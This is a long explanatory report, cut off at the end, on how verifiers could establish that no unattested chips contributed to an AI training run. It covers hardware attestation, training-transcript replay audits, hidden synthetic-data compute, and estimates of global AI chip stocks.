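# Proving that no unattested chips contributed to an AI training run

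## What attestation proves and what it leaves open

Hardware attestation lets a computer chip give a distant party signed evidence of which device it is and what software it started with. Nvidia builds it into its recent data-center chips, and AI governance researchers hope to use it to check developers' claims about how they trained their models. One such claim is that attested chips did all the work. The developer making the claim is the prover, and whoever has to decide whether to believe it is the verifier. An unattested chip is any AI chip whose work is not covered by the attestation the verifier has checked. Checking the attested chips cannot show that no unattested chip contributed, so the verifier needs evidence from another source.

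### Training runs and the chips that do them

An AI model is a file of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. To train it, the developer feeds it a batch of data, calculates how each weight should change to improve the output, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats with the next batch. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition on large tables of numbers, and AI chips such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPUs do many of these calculations at once. A large run still needs thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results so that they all work on the same version of the model. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, explains that this is why developers usually put the machines in one building. But an update calculated on a chip elsewhere works just as well if it arrives in time.

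A training run's size is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. An H100 is rated at 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers (chips work faster but less precisely when they use fewer bits per number). At that speed, one H100 would do about 6 × 10^22 FLOP in two years, so a run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 16,000 H100s running nonstop at their rated speed for that long. Parshall puts the requirement at roughly 20,000.

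Chips differ in speed, so researchers convert a mix of chips into H100-equivalents, or H100e. In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has a ratio of about 2.3, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses 16-bit speed. Parshall always uses 16-bit speed. Two H100e figures may therefore not be comparable if they are based on different speeds.

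### How a chip attests

According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, each GPU leaves the factory with a private key fused into its hardware. A private key is a secret number used to sign data so that anyone can check the signature, but nobody without the number can forge it. Nvidia signs a certificate for this device key, the device key signs a certificate for a second key, and the second key signs the chip's reports.

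Most of a report's content comes from start-up, when the chip loads its built-in software and calculates a short fingerprint of each piece, called a measurement, which changes if anyone has altered the piece. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip returns a signed report containing the measurements and that number, which stops the prover from handing over an old report. The verifier then follows the certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate, checks that Nvidia has revoked none of them, checks the report's signature, and compares each measurement with a list of approved values. Nvidia keeps the list, and its *Architecture Overview* describes a cloud service that will do the comparison for the verifier.

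*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the equivalent system in AMD's server processors, lists what a dishonest host could do to a customer without attestation: run the work unencrypted, alter the code before loading it, or run another program altogether. Attestation lets the customer detect these cases.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the contents of an attestation result, including the driver version, the firmware version, whether the measurements match and whether the random number matches. None of these entries records what the chip went on to compute. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) adds that the scheme depends on trust in the vendor's keys and does not show the verifier where the machine is.

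*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes narrowing some of these gaps by having chips also sign workload certificates, which state that particular code and data produced a particular model. Each chip could keep a protected count of the certificates it has issued, so that a prover could not delete one unnoticed. The certificates could also record the chip-hours used, which would have to add up to all the hours the prover's chips were running. Only a limited version of such certificates exists, and the hardware security features they rely on have a mixed record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its and AMD's features of this type. Someone who extracts a chip's key can use it to sign false certificates.

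Even if the hardware were perfect, an attestation report would cover only the chip that produced it. *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's standard for remote attestation, describes the reporting device as one that produces "believable information about itself". If a verifier holds valid reports from 20,000 chips, those chips may have done the entire run, or they may have done four fifths of it while another 5,000 chips in an unlisted building did the rest. The verifier would receive the same reports in either case, so examining them cannot show which one is true. Collecting reports from more chips would not solve this problem. Because a remote verifier cannot distinguish a chip that sends no report from a chip that does not exist, it cannot count the missing reports either.

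Baker and colleagues suggest two ways to deal with an unattested chip wired into the same machine as attested ones. Each chip in the cluster could require a certificate from its neighbours, or the controlling processor could log the identity of every chip it directs. Neither would detect a model that was partly trained on unattested chips elsewhere and copied in as an ordinary file, unless the run's own record revealed it.

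### Correctness and completeness

In arms control, a declaration is correct if what it states is true and complete if it leaves nothing out. The terms come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks states' declarations of nuclear material. Parshall applies them to AI. Correctness means that the identified chips are doing what the declaration states, and completeness means that every chip able to train a model is accounted for. Attestation is evidence of correctness. Establishing completeness requires what the IAEA calls a capability to detect undeclared material and activities. Completeness is hard to establish even for nuclear material. According to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, in 2024 the agency could vouch for all nuclear material in 75 of the 137 states where it had its fullest access, and in 61 it could vouch only for what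 the state had declared.

Baker and colleagues built on the IAEA's distinction to define four subgoals. If a verifier achieves all four, it follows that the prover has not used AI chips at large scale in a way that breaks the rules.

| Subgoal | What the verifier must establish | How a prover might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Declared uses of chips happened as declared | Give a false account of how a model was trained |
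| 1B | Declared uses comply with the rules | Deploy a model openly without a required approval and hope nobody notices |
| 2A | Declared clusters have no large undeclared uses | Lend chips in a known data center to a secret run |
| 2B | There are no large undeclared clusters | Run chips in a hidden building, in a hidden room of a known one, or scattered over many sites |

Subgoals 2A and 2B together cover the claim that no unattested chips contributed to the run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that developers use their chips for research and for serving models to customers as well as for training. Subgoal 2A matters because chips that a developer has declared as serving customers could be helping with the run. Subgoal 2B covers chips that appear in no declaration.

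The claim is hard to prove because it rules out every unattested chip. A developer who wanted to show only that a certain model came from certain code and data would need just 1A. The subgoals also depend on one another. Adding up chip-hours under 2A works only if the verifier already knows how many chips there are, which is partly a matter for 2B. A prover who means to cheat will pick the easiest route, so a verifier with a 99% chance of catching misuse of known data centers and a 30% chance of finding hidden ones has, in practice, a 30% chance of catching that prover.

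Many technical proposals nevertheless leave 2B to others. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, design a device that fingerprints all data entering or leaving a data center, so that an auditor can later demand the data behind any fingerprint. They address 1A and 2A and exclude undeclared computing entirely. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that inspectors review training code, but acknowledges that the review covers only monitored chips and cannot rule out training in secret data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the policies in eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals gave more attention to keeping known facilities under control than to finding hidden ones. This division of labour is reasonable, since a device on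 one data center's cables cannot detect another data center, but it makes the resulting assurances conditional on the verifier's list of data centers being complete.

Tamper-proof chips might help with 2B. Baker and colleagues discuss chips that refuse to run without a regular sign of compliance, so a hidden cluster of them would be useless to its owner. Such chips would help with future production, but somebody would still have to find the factories and the older clusters first, by means that have little to do with chip security.

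### Who is asking

How much of this a verifier can do depends on who the verifier is. A customer renting chips can ask for attestation of their own workload, which is usually all they want. An auditor can ask for whatever access the developer has agreed to give. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, an auditor spends a few weeks with access to the models and some additional company information, which would reveal little about hardware. The highest, which the paper describes as "treaty-grade", requires continuous checks designed to detect active deception and a full understanding of the company's computing hardware. Even this level covers only one company, so if a partner firm or a friendly government secretly lent the company chips, the auditor would have no right to search the lender's buildings.

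A national regulator has powers over firms that never volunteered. It can require cloud companies to report large customers, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that much of the necessary data already exists in their billing and fraud-detection systems. The paper identifies incomplete data as the weak point, because each provider sees only its own customers, nobody adds up the figures across providers, and chips that developers keep on their own premises are missing. A regulator can fill some of the gap with electricity records and inspections, but its authority stops at the border, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that developers can rent data centers in other jurisdictions.

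Attestation is hardest to rely on when the verifier is a rival state, because the prover's government may have the chip designer, the cloud company and the developer all working together to deceive it. A signature made with the vendor's key may then be very weak evidence. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that current confidential-computing hardware, which includes attestation features, is secure against all state-level attackers. It reports that estimates of what it would take to build hardware both states could rely on range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. A rival state can demand only what a treaty grants it, such as inspections or interviews with staff, but it can also use its intelligence services without permission.

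### Why the claim needs a threshold

Taken literally, the claim that no unattested chips contributed to a training run covers every AI chip in the world, down to a single card in a university basement. A verifier cannot prove this without looking everywhere, but can put an upper limit on the share of buildings that hold chips. If a verifier inspects 300 randomly chosen buildings with a method that never misses a chip and finds none, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such buildings hold any. A larger sample would lower that percentage but could not show that no building holds any.

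A testable claim therefore has to take roughly this form: the verifier is at least *p* confident that unattested chips contributed less than *T* FLOP to the run. *T* is the compute threshold above which hidden activity would matter. Baker and colleagues mention 90% as a value of *p* that a verifier might find sufficient, though a state relying on the answer for its security could well want more.

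Proposed thresholds vary widely. Baker and colleagues are concerned with thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Two thousand H100s at full rated speed would do about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in three months. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, would exempt only clusters below about 16 H100e from registration, and Parshall uses this limit. One cluster of that size would do about 10^24 FLOP in two years. That is 0.1% of a 10^27 FLOP run, so a verifier interested only in that run could probably ignore it. A hundred such clusters could do 10% of the run, which would be too much to ignore.

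A lower threshold is safer but much harder to check. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the threshold falls, finding hidden capacity is the first part of verification to become intractable, because small sites look like ordinary buildings and there are so many of those. Even a high threshold requires a very complete chip inventory. They cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If those chips are treated as equal to H100s, a two-year run of 10^27 FLOP would need 20,000 of them, or about one in a thousand. An inventory that was 99% complete could therefore miss enough chips for ten such runs. Small amounts of hidden work can also add up across subgoals, with some done in known data centers and some outside them, so Baker and colleagues suggest holding each subgoal to, say, half the overall threshold.

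A verifier would sensibly start with the run's own record, which is the easiest place to search and may contain traces of outside help. The verifier would then count the AI chips that manufacturers have made, use a registry to identify their owners, check that the chips are where the registry places them, and use known smuggling cases to estimate how many are missing. Chips too old to attest need separate checks. Next, the verifier would review data center declarations and search for what they omit, looking first for large sites and then for training spread over many small ones. Finally, the verifier would compare the capacity still unaccounted for with *T*.

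## Checking the training run's own record for outside compute

Chips outside the declared cluster can contribute to a training run without being connected to the cluster. They might calculate some of the weight updates, generate text for the model to learn from, or run experiments that the developer uses to choose settings. Whether the developer's record of the run exposes a contribution depends largely on what the outside chips had to send into the cluster.

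| Work done on outside chips | What reaches the declared cluster | When |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating weight updates | Gradients (the changes a batch of data suggests) or altered weights | Throughout the run |
| Training the starting weights | One file of weights | Before the run |
| Generating synthetic data, or a "teacher" model's answers for the new model to imitate | Text or other data | Before or during the run |
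| Producing reinforcement-learning attempts | Attempts at tasks, with scores | During the run |
| Running experiments to choose the settings | A few numbers or lines of code | Mostly before the run |

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems. A program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The attempts have to come from a recent version of the model, so whoever produces them needs a recent copy of its weights.

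### Tracing the weights back to random numbers

Training from scratch starts with random weights. Every later version of the weights follows from the version before it, the next batch of data and the settings, so anyone with all of that information can repeat the calculation. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that developers keep it in a training transcript. The transcript contains the settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the developer saves at intervals. The settings include a seed, a short number that generates the random starting weights. A verifier would use the transcript roughly as follows:

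1. Before training, the developer fixes the settings and the order of the data and gives the verifier a hash of each (a fingerprint like the measurements in an attestation report).
2. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint and sends the verifier its hash.
3. Afterwards, the verifier picks some segments at random, each running from one checkpoint to the next.
4. The developer supplies the checkpoints and data for those segments. The verifier confirms that they match the hashes, repeats the training, and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end of the segment.
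5. The verifier regenerates the starting weights from the seed and confirms that the last checkpoint is the finished model.

The developer must not know in advance which segments the verifier will choose, or it could make only those correct. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for this kind of spot-check, therefore draws the segments using a random value that does not exist until the developer has committed to the hashes, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger. Shavit points out that without the seed, a developer could report one long run as several short ones, each "starting" where the last one ended. To protect trade secrets, the segments would be re-run on a small cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection.

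The method descends from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which was meant to establish who had trained a model. A cheater in that setting wants to fake a training record using less compute than the training took. Shavit's prover is more dangerous because it has the real transcript to work from and might be willing to do the training twice to hide what it did. After other researchers found ways to fool the original method, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) combined re-running with tests that need less compute, and covered all the attacks published by then. Baker and colleagues caution that experimental tests of these defences have been limited, and that the defences are rules of thumb that a new attack might get around.

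### How much re-running catches

Suppose a run has *N* steps, of which *k* are false, and the verifier re-runs *s* of them at random. The chance of finding at least one false step is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, give the results for a verifier who checks 10 steps out of 200. The chance is 5% if one step is false, 23% if five are, and 41% if ten are.

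A prover using outside chips would want *k* to be small. It could train a copy of the model elsewhere for a month and swap the result into the declared run. Only the step with the swap would then fail, since every later step follows correctly from the new weights. In a run of 100,000 steps, re-running 1% of them would catch a single swap 1% of the time. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, even that much checking would take 10^24 FLOP, which is about what 1,000 H100s can do in a month at 40% of their rated speed.

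Tests that take little compute and can be run on every segment are a better defence against a swap. One test, from the 2023 work on training data, is to plot how far the weights move between checkpoints. A month of outside training would probably show up as a jump. Baker and colleagues add that a model tends to remember the data it saw most recently, so a checkpoint that shows no memory of its supposed last batches is suspect. The prover could avoid a jump by spreading the imported change over 1,000 steps, but re-running a random 1% of the steps would then almost certainly include at least one of them.

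### The cost of a run that others can repeat

Re-running a segment on another machine rarely gives exactly the same weights. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the last digits, and different chips add in different orders. A verifier can tolerate small differences, or the developer can force every calculation into a fixed order so that the results match bit for bit.

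*OVIG* (2026) takes the tolerant approach because exact replay is hard to deploy in training software optimized for speed. It compares gradients and accepts differences up to a limit set by experiment. *SciCheck* compares the final weights, measuring the error relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. The disadvantage of the tolerant approach is that a prover can try to hide small changes within the tolerance.

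The largest demonstration of exact replay among these projects is *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), from the company Gensyn. The team trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters (weights) on 400 billion tokens (pieces of text), using 48 H100s for 29.5 days. They recorded a hash at every step and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on a single machine, including an ordinary processor or an Apple computer, and should get the same bits. On the full cluster, training was about five times slower than with optimized software, and nearly seven times slower with hashing. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, so a 10^26 FLOP run would be about 25,000 times larger.

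Exact replay takes less computation if the verifier uses the same type of chip and software as the developer. Xia and colleagues used this approach to replay 2,100 steps of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) exactly, on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. For the 7-billion-parameter models, recording the run in a replayable form lengthened training by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the texts. In tests on a smaller model, an honest run passed all 29 audits, and runs with altered steps failed all nine of theirs.

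Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose that the developer prove sampled training steps with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a calculation is correct without revealing the data. Each proof would also update a running total of the FLOP used, so the developer could commit to a limit in advance. They estimate an overhead of 2–10% for a model of 405 billion parameters. The scheme is still a design, and they expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months. The riskiest part is proving the backward half of a training step, where the computer calculates the gradients. They say nobody has yet demonstrated such a proof for a full language model in the number formats that GPUs use.

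Honest runs will also fail some exact checks, because chips occasionally make silent errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the rate at one per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, so a run of ten million GPU-hours would have 100 to 1,000 errors. If that run had 100,000 steps, up to 1% of them could fail to replay. The verifier would need a way to tell these failures from deliberate changes, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list as an open problem.

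### Which chips did the arithmetic

A successful replay shows that a step is correct, but an outside chip that does the same calculation correctly will produce the same numbers. Xia and colleagues state that passing their audit does not establish how much computing the provider used. The verifier therefore needs another way to connect the transcript to the declared chips.

A verifier can compare the work in the transcript with what the attested chips could have done during the run. At 40% of their rated speed, 20,000 H100s would need 146 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP. The run would take just as long if they ran at 36% and outside chips did a tenth of the work. To detect this, the verifier would need to know the chips' actual speed quite precisely. Baker and colleagues report that chips can run at anything from under 1% to around 90% of their maximum speed, depending on the task and the software,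 so this check is weak without workload certificates or power measurements.

Shavit's own solution is to have each chip occasionally save a hash of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a transcript that leads to each saved hash. Shavit calculates how many visits would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP within 30 days of its end. If chips save a hash every ten days on average, 60 visits a year are enough for an owner of 100,000 chips, and about 6,000 are enough for a stock of ten million. But inspectors can only visit chips they know about.

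The verifier can also watch what enters the cluster. Outside chips that calculate updates must send their results into it, and one full set of weights for a model of 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes. The fingerprinting device that Cankaya and colleagues propose would record this traffic at a point where it is unencrypted. The developer would store the data itself and submit any part the verifier asked about to a secure facility for examination. The developer would then have to explain any gradients or weights that arrived in the middle of a run.

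Nobody has yet tested the design in hardware. A software simulation handled 39 megabits per second, while a typical data center link carries 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues cite existing equipment that performs similar processing at full speed. They designed the device mainly to stop a prover from secretly taking results out, and they leave the problem of hidden information in incoming data for future work. The device must also be the only way for data to enter. Someone could bypass it by carrying in a hard drive, so the building also needs guards or cameras.

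### Which routes the record closes

If the transcript covers every step from the seed to the final weights, a verifier can largely rule out outside weight updates. If an update is left out, the recorded steps no longer lead to the final weights, while a disclosed update adds to the total work, which the verifier can compare with what the declared chips could have done. This conclusion is only as strong as the sampling, the low-compute tests and the evidence linking the work to the declared chips.

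Outside starting weights are easier to exclude, because the verifier can check whether the seed reproduces them. Many developers start from an existing model, in which case the verifier also needs that model's transcript, and so on back to a random start. If the starting point is another company's published model without a transcript, the claim that attested chips did all the work is false. The verifier could still accept a narrower claim that covers only the later training.

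Synthetic data remains an open problem because the transcript proves that the model learned from a certain file but doesn't show how much compute went into producing it. Baker and colleagues suggest asking the developer to trace a random sample of the data to its origin, such as a position in a public dataset, a named supplier or the program that generated it. They also suggest that any model used on a large scale should have a declared training history, which would cover teacher models. These checks would work well against a careless developer, but a determined one could pass off machine-written text as a supplier's human-written text. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that suppliers and public datasets may be compromised.

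Reinforcement learning is harder to record because the model produces the data during training, so, as Shavit notes, the developer cannot commit to it beforehand. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues do not yet cover this type of training, but they suggest that the developer could commit to the random seed behind each attempt, which would let the verifier regenerate the attempt from the right checkpoint. This would again show that the attempts are genuine, but not which chips made them. The traffic record may help more here than with ordinary synthetic data, because outside chips would need fresh copies of the weights, and the cluster would have to send these out as large files. However, developers also send weights to other data centers to serve customers, so the verifier would have to follow each copy to its destination.

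The experiments behind the settings leave the least evidence. Even a complete record of a training run can omit them, as OPEN-1B shows. In an earlier run, Donaghy and colleagues saw the gradients begin to grow after about 116 billion tokens, traced the problem to a software fault, and changed both the software and the model's design. The final model benefited, but an auditor who replayed every step of the final run would not learn how much computing the discovery took. If a developer made such discoveries on hidden chips, an employee could remember the results and apply them on the declared cluster. The parties therefore have to decide whether experiments count as a contribution. If they do, the run's record cannot show whether outside chips contributed.

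### A run with a perfect record and hidden help

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP on attested chips. The seed reproduces the starting weights, every step replays correctly, and the declared chips account for all 10^26 FLOP. But some of the training text came from a teacher model with 400 billion parameters, and generating that text took another 10^25 FLOP on unrecorded chips. The true total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so hidden chips did about 9% of the work. At 40% of rated speed, the hidden work would take about 3,250 H100s three months.

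Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so the teacher could have generated about 12.5 trillion tokens. If the developer kept the best tenth, the cluster would have received 1.25 trillion tokens, or around 5 terabytes of text. A 100-gigabit link can carry that in about seven minutes. The traffic record would contain the text, which the developer could truthfully describe as training data.

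Even if the verifier realised that a machine had written the text and knew the size of the teacher, it would calculate only 10^24 FLOP from the tokens that arrived. The other nine tenths of the work went into text that the developer discarded. The calculation would also miss the teacher's training, which could have taken more compute than generating all the text. If the compute threshold *T* for this run were 10^24 FLOP, the hidden work would be ten times the threshold, even with no false entries in the transcript.

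### Training across several data centers

If a training run uses only one data center, a verifier can treat incoming gradients as suspicious. If the developer splits the run across four declared sites, gradients constantly enter and leave each one, and a hidden fifth site could send in gradients too. To detect them, the verifier would have to match each gradient entering a site with a record of the same gradient leaving another declared site, and investigate any that had no match.

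Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave training runs that span several sites out of their basic design and list them as an open problem. Their method needs an observation point on every link between machines, but different companies or authorities may control parts of the connection between sites. The sites' records must also agree, even though their clocks differ slightly and messages arrive with varying delays. If two companies share the run, each may have reasons not to show the verifier its part.

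Replay also becomes harder. If the sites use different chips, the developer must either accept a slowdown like OPEN-1B's or settle for approximate matches. The machines also have to combine their gradients in a fixed order. Within OPEN-1B's single cluster, this made the exchange 1.13 times slower than the standard method with two groups of eight GPUs and 3.5 times slower with six groups, partly because six is not a power of two. A similar scheme might slow the exchange considerably more between cities, where connections are slower than within a building.

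### Does a surprisingly good model point to hidden chips?

A model's performance improves fairly predictably with the compute used to train it, a relationship known as a scaling law. If a model does much better than its declared compute predicts, undeclared chips are one possible explanation. Baker and colleagues include a version of this test among their checks, in which a run's checkpoints should improve along the curve that scaling laws predict. They warn that such trends are imprecise and may hold only in a limited range of cases.

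The test is not sensitive enough for a contribution like the one in the example. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and loss falls slowly as compute grows. Suppose loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.05. Then 10% more compute lowers the loss by only about 0.5%, and doubling the compute lowers it by about 3.4%. Shavit argues that missing a violation that less than doubles the compute may therefore not matter much. That is reasonable for more training of the same kind, but less so for a teacher model, which can pass on abilities that took far more compute to acquire.

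Differences in method can easily be larger than this. Donaghy and colleagues compared their model with one of the same design, trained on the same data in the same order but with a more precise number format. After 400 billion tokens, their losses differed by about 0.2. Under the same assumed power law, a model with a loss of around 2.5 would need more than four times the compute to make up that difference. A verifier who judged the better model by the other's curve would therefore have suspected a large amount of hidden compute where there was none. Better data can have the same effect, as can training specifically for the verifier's tests.

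A verifier with access to the transcript could train small models on the trusted cluster, using the developer's own code and data, and predict from them how the full-sized model should perform. This would be better than comparing developers with one another because it would remove most of the uncertainty about methods. A large discrepancy between predicted and actual performance would be a good reason to re-run more segments. The test would not detect hidden work on the data, since the small models would benefit from the same data. An unremarkable result would also not clear the developer, who may have used hidden chips to make up for a poor method.

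### What is left to establish about other chips

Once the verifier has checked a well-kept transcript, it no longer has to consider every chip elsewhere in the world that could have supplied weight updates. Its main concern is then chips that could have produced data, attempts or experimental results worth more than *T*.

Chips that generate synthetic data are in some ways harder to find than chips that calculate updates together, because they have less need to sit in one building. Shavit notes that using a finished model requires much less communication between chips than training does and can be done on consumer GPUs, so a developer could generate the data on scattered or outdated hardware, months or years before the declared run began. Shavit also points out that publishing transcripts would not prove that a company had trained no other models, and an undisclosed model could have generated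 the data. The verifier therefore still needs to know how many AI chips exist and how much work the unattested ones could have done, including before the run.

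## Counting the AI chips that have been made

A verifier cannot count hidden chips directly, but can estimate their capacity by subtraction. The verifier adds up the AI chips that manufacturers have made, then takes away those that no longer exist and those it has checked:

unaccounted compute = opening stock + production − retirements − verified chips

Opening stock is the capacity that existed on the day the count begins. Production covers every chip finished since then, including unsold chips. Retirements are chips that have worn out or that their owners have destroyed. A prover could report chips as scrapped but keep them, so a cautious verifier would subtract only those whose destruction somebody witnessed. Verified chips are those the verifier has confirmed by attestation or inspection. All four terms must use the same date and unit.

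The remainder is small compared with the terms that produce it, so a modest error in one of them can be larger than the remainder itself. An error of 5% on 20 million H100e of production is 1 million H100e. Here is an invented example, in millions of H100e:

| Term | Estimate | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 0.5 | ±0.25 |
| Production | 20 | ±1.0 |
| Retirements | 0.3 | ±0.15 |
| Verified chips | 18 | ±0.2 |
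| Unaccounted compute | 2.2 | ±1.1 to ±1.6 |

If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 1.1 million H100e. If they all push the remainder in the same direction, they add up to 1.6 million. If the verifier checks another 2 million H100e, the remainder falls to 0.2 million but the error hardly changes, so about 1.3 million H100e could still be missing even if the errors are independent. To lower that figure much further, the verifier needs a better production count.

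### Working out chip numbers from revenue

The most detailed public count comes from Epoch AI. Chip companies rarely publish unit sales, so the researchers mostly work from revenue, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales count explains. For Nvidia, the largest seller, they proceed as follows:

1. They take Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware, which came to about $100 billion in the financial year ending in January 2025.
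2. They divide it among chip models, mainly using what Nvidia's managers told investors.
3. They divide each model's revenue by its estimated average price.
4. They convert the resulting number of chips into H100e, using 8-bit speed.

A chip count estimated from revenue depends on the assumed price per chip. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue up to October 2025 to Nvidia's Hopper-generation H100 and H200 chips. That is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000.

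A statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is a partial check on the model, although the researchers also considered it when they set their Hopper prices. Huang said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. The model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so its total was only about 2% too low. But a Blackwell is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the shortfall in computing power was about 850,000 H100e, or 7%. The gap is smaller if some of the Blackwells were slower versions. Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwells because Nvidia had begun to count the two pieces of silicon in each package separately, so a verifier who took that figure at face value would have counted 3 million chips too many.

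Estimates for other companies rest on less evidence. Google buys its TPUs from the chip company Broadcom, and Epoch AI estimates the price from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin. Its median estimate for the TPUv7 is $12,000, while a semiconductor research firm estimated $8,000. At the lower price, the same spending would buy 50% more chips. For Amazon's Trainium2, Epoch AI first estimated 2.5 million chips, partly from satellite images of two data centers. Amazon then announced in an earnings release that it had 1.4 million, which lowered the estimate by more than 700,000 H100e.

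Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* run from about two thirds of the median to one and a half times the median. Adding many estimates together makes the total more reliable if their errors are independent. But errors from a mistaken assumption that affects several estimates, such as one about how Nvidia prices its chips, do not average out.

By this method, companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, more than half of it in that year. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, updated in November 2026, puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100e, twice as much as in the second. It also finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those in 2025, the total will pass 45 million H100e by the end of the year, and a 5% error in it will be more than 2 million H100e.

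The count begins in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for most other designers, so it leaves out earlier chips, which makes the total too low. It also does not subtract retired chips, which makes the total too high. Epoch AI expects both effects to be small because recent sales are much larger than earlier ones.

### Tracing chips to owners

Epoch AI also estimates who owns the chips. Its *Methodology* (2026) for these estimates assigns TPUs to Google, Trainium chips to Amazon and Huawei's chips to Chinese customers. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's sales among buyers using Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending.

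Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 20.2 million chips comes from this count. Of these, 15.7 million have a named corporate owner. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to other owners. These figures are almost certainly in H100 equivalents (H100e) rather than physical chips, since they match Epoch AI's totals in that unit. Anyone searching for the hardware would need the number of physical chips, and 3.36 million H100e could be 1.3 million Blackwells or more than 10 million A100s, the generation before the H100.

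The "other" owners listed in Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership include smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, firms that buy their own machines, national laboratories and government-backed projects. Epoch AI cannot say how many chips each owner has, so a secret buyer's chips could go unnoticed in this category.

The 15.7 million H100e with named owners are chips that companies probably bought, but they do not count as verified chips in the balance. The count does not include their locations, and the owner is often not the user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 while owning very little hardware.

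A bookkeeping mistake can easily look like hidden capacity. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that on 15 April 2026 the researchers found they had not subtracted the Nvidia chips owned by Oracle, a cloud company, from the "Other" category. This inflated both the category and the overall total by around 1 million H100e, or 5%. A verifier looking for hidden chips would naturally start with "Other", and would have found enough nonexistent chips for 50 two-year training runs of 10^27 FLOP each. Koopmanschap and Barten's total is close to the corrected one, so it probably does not include the error.

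Customs records provide a partly separate check. From these and data on domestic production, Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has ended up in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), the source of the ownership count, puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025. The two figures need not agree, because the first measures location and the second ownership, and they cover different periods. Smuggled chips may also explain part of the gap. The ownership figure leaves them out, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they make up about 3% of the world's stock.

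### Chips sold and chips running

Perhaps 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reaches this figure by assuming that a chip starts running one quarter after its sale. A two-quarter delay would give 12 million. Under these two assumptions, between 4 and 8 million H100e would have been in transit, in storage or awaiting installation, which is more than the whole "other owners" category.

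A verifier should assume that any delivered chip could be running, unless it has seen that the chip is still in its crate. Chips that haven't been installed cannot contribute to a training run, but the lower figure excludes them using an average installation delay, and a prover could install its chips faster than average. CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025, but only weeks by the end of the year.

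Revenue can also lag behind chip production. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had started shipping its new Rubin chips in 2026 but had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter. A count based on revenue would have missed those chips at first.

### Checking the count against the supply of parts

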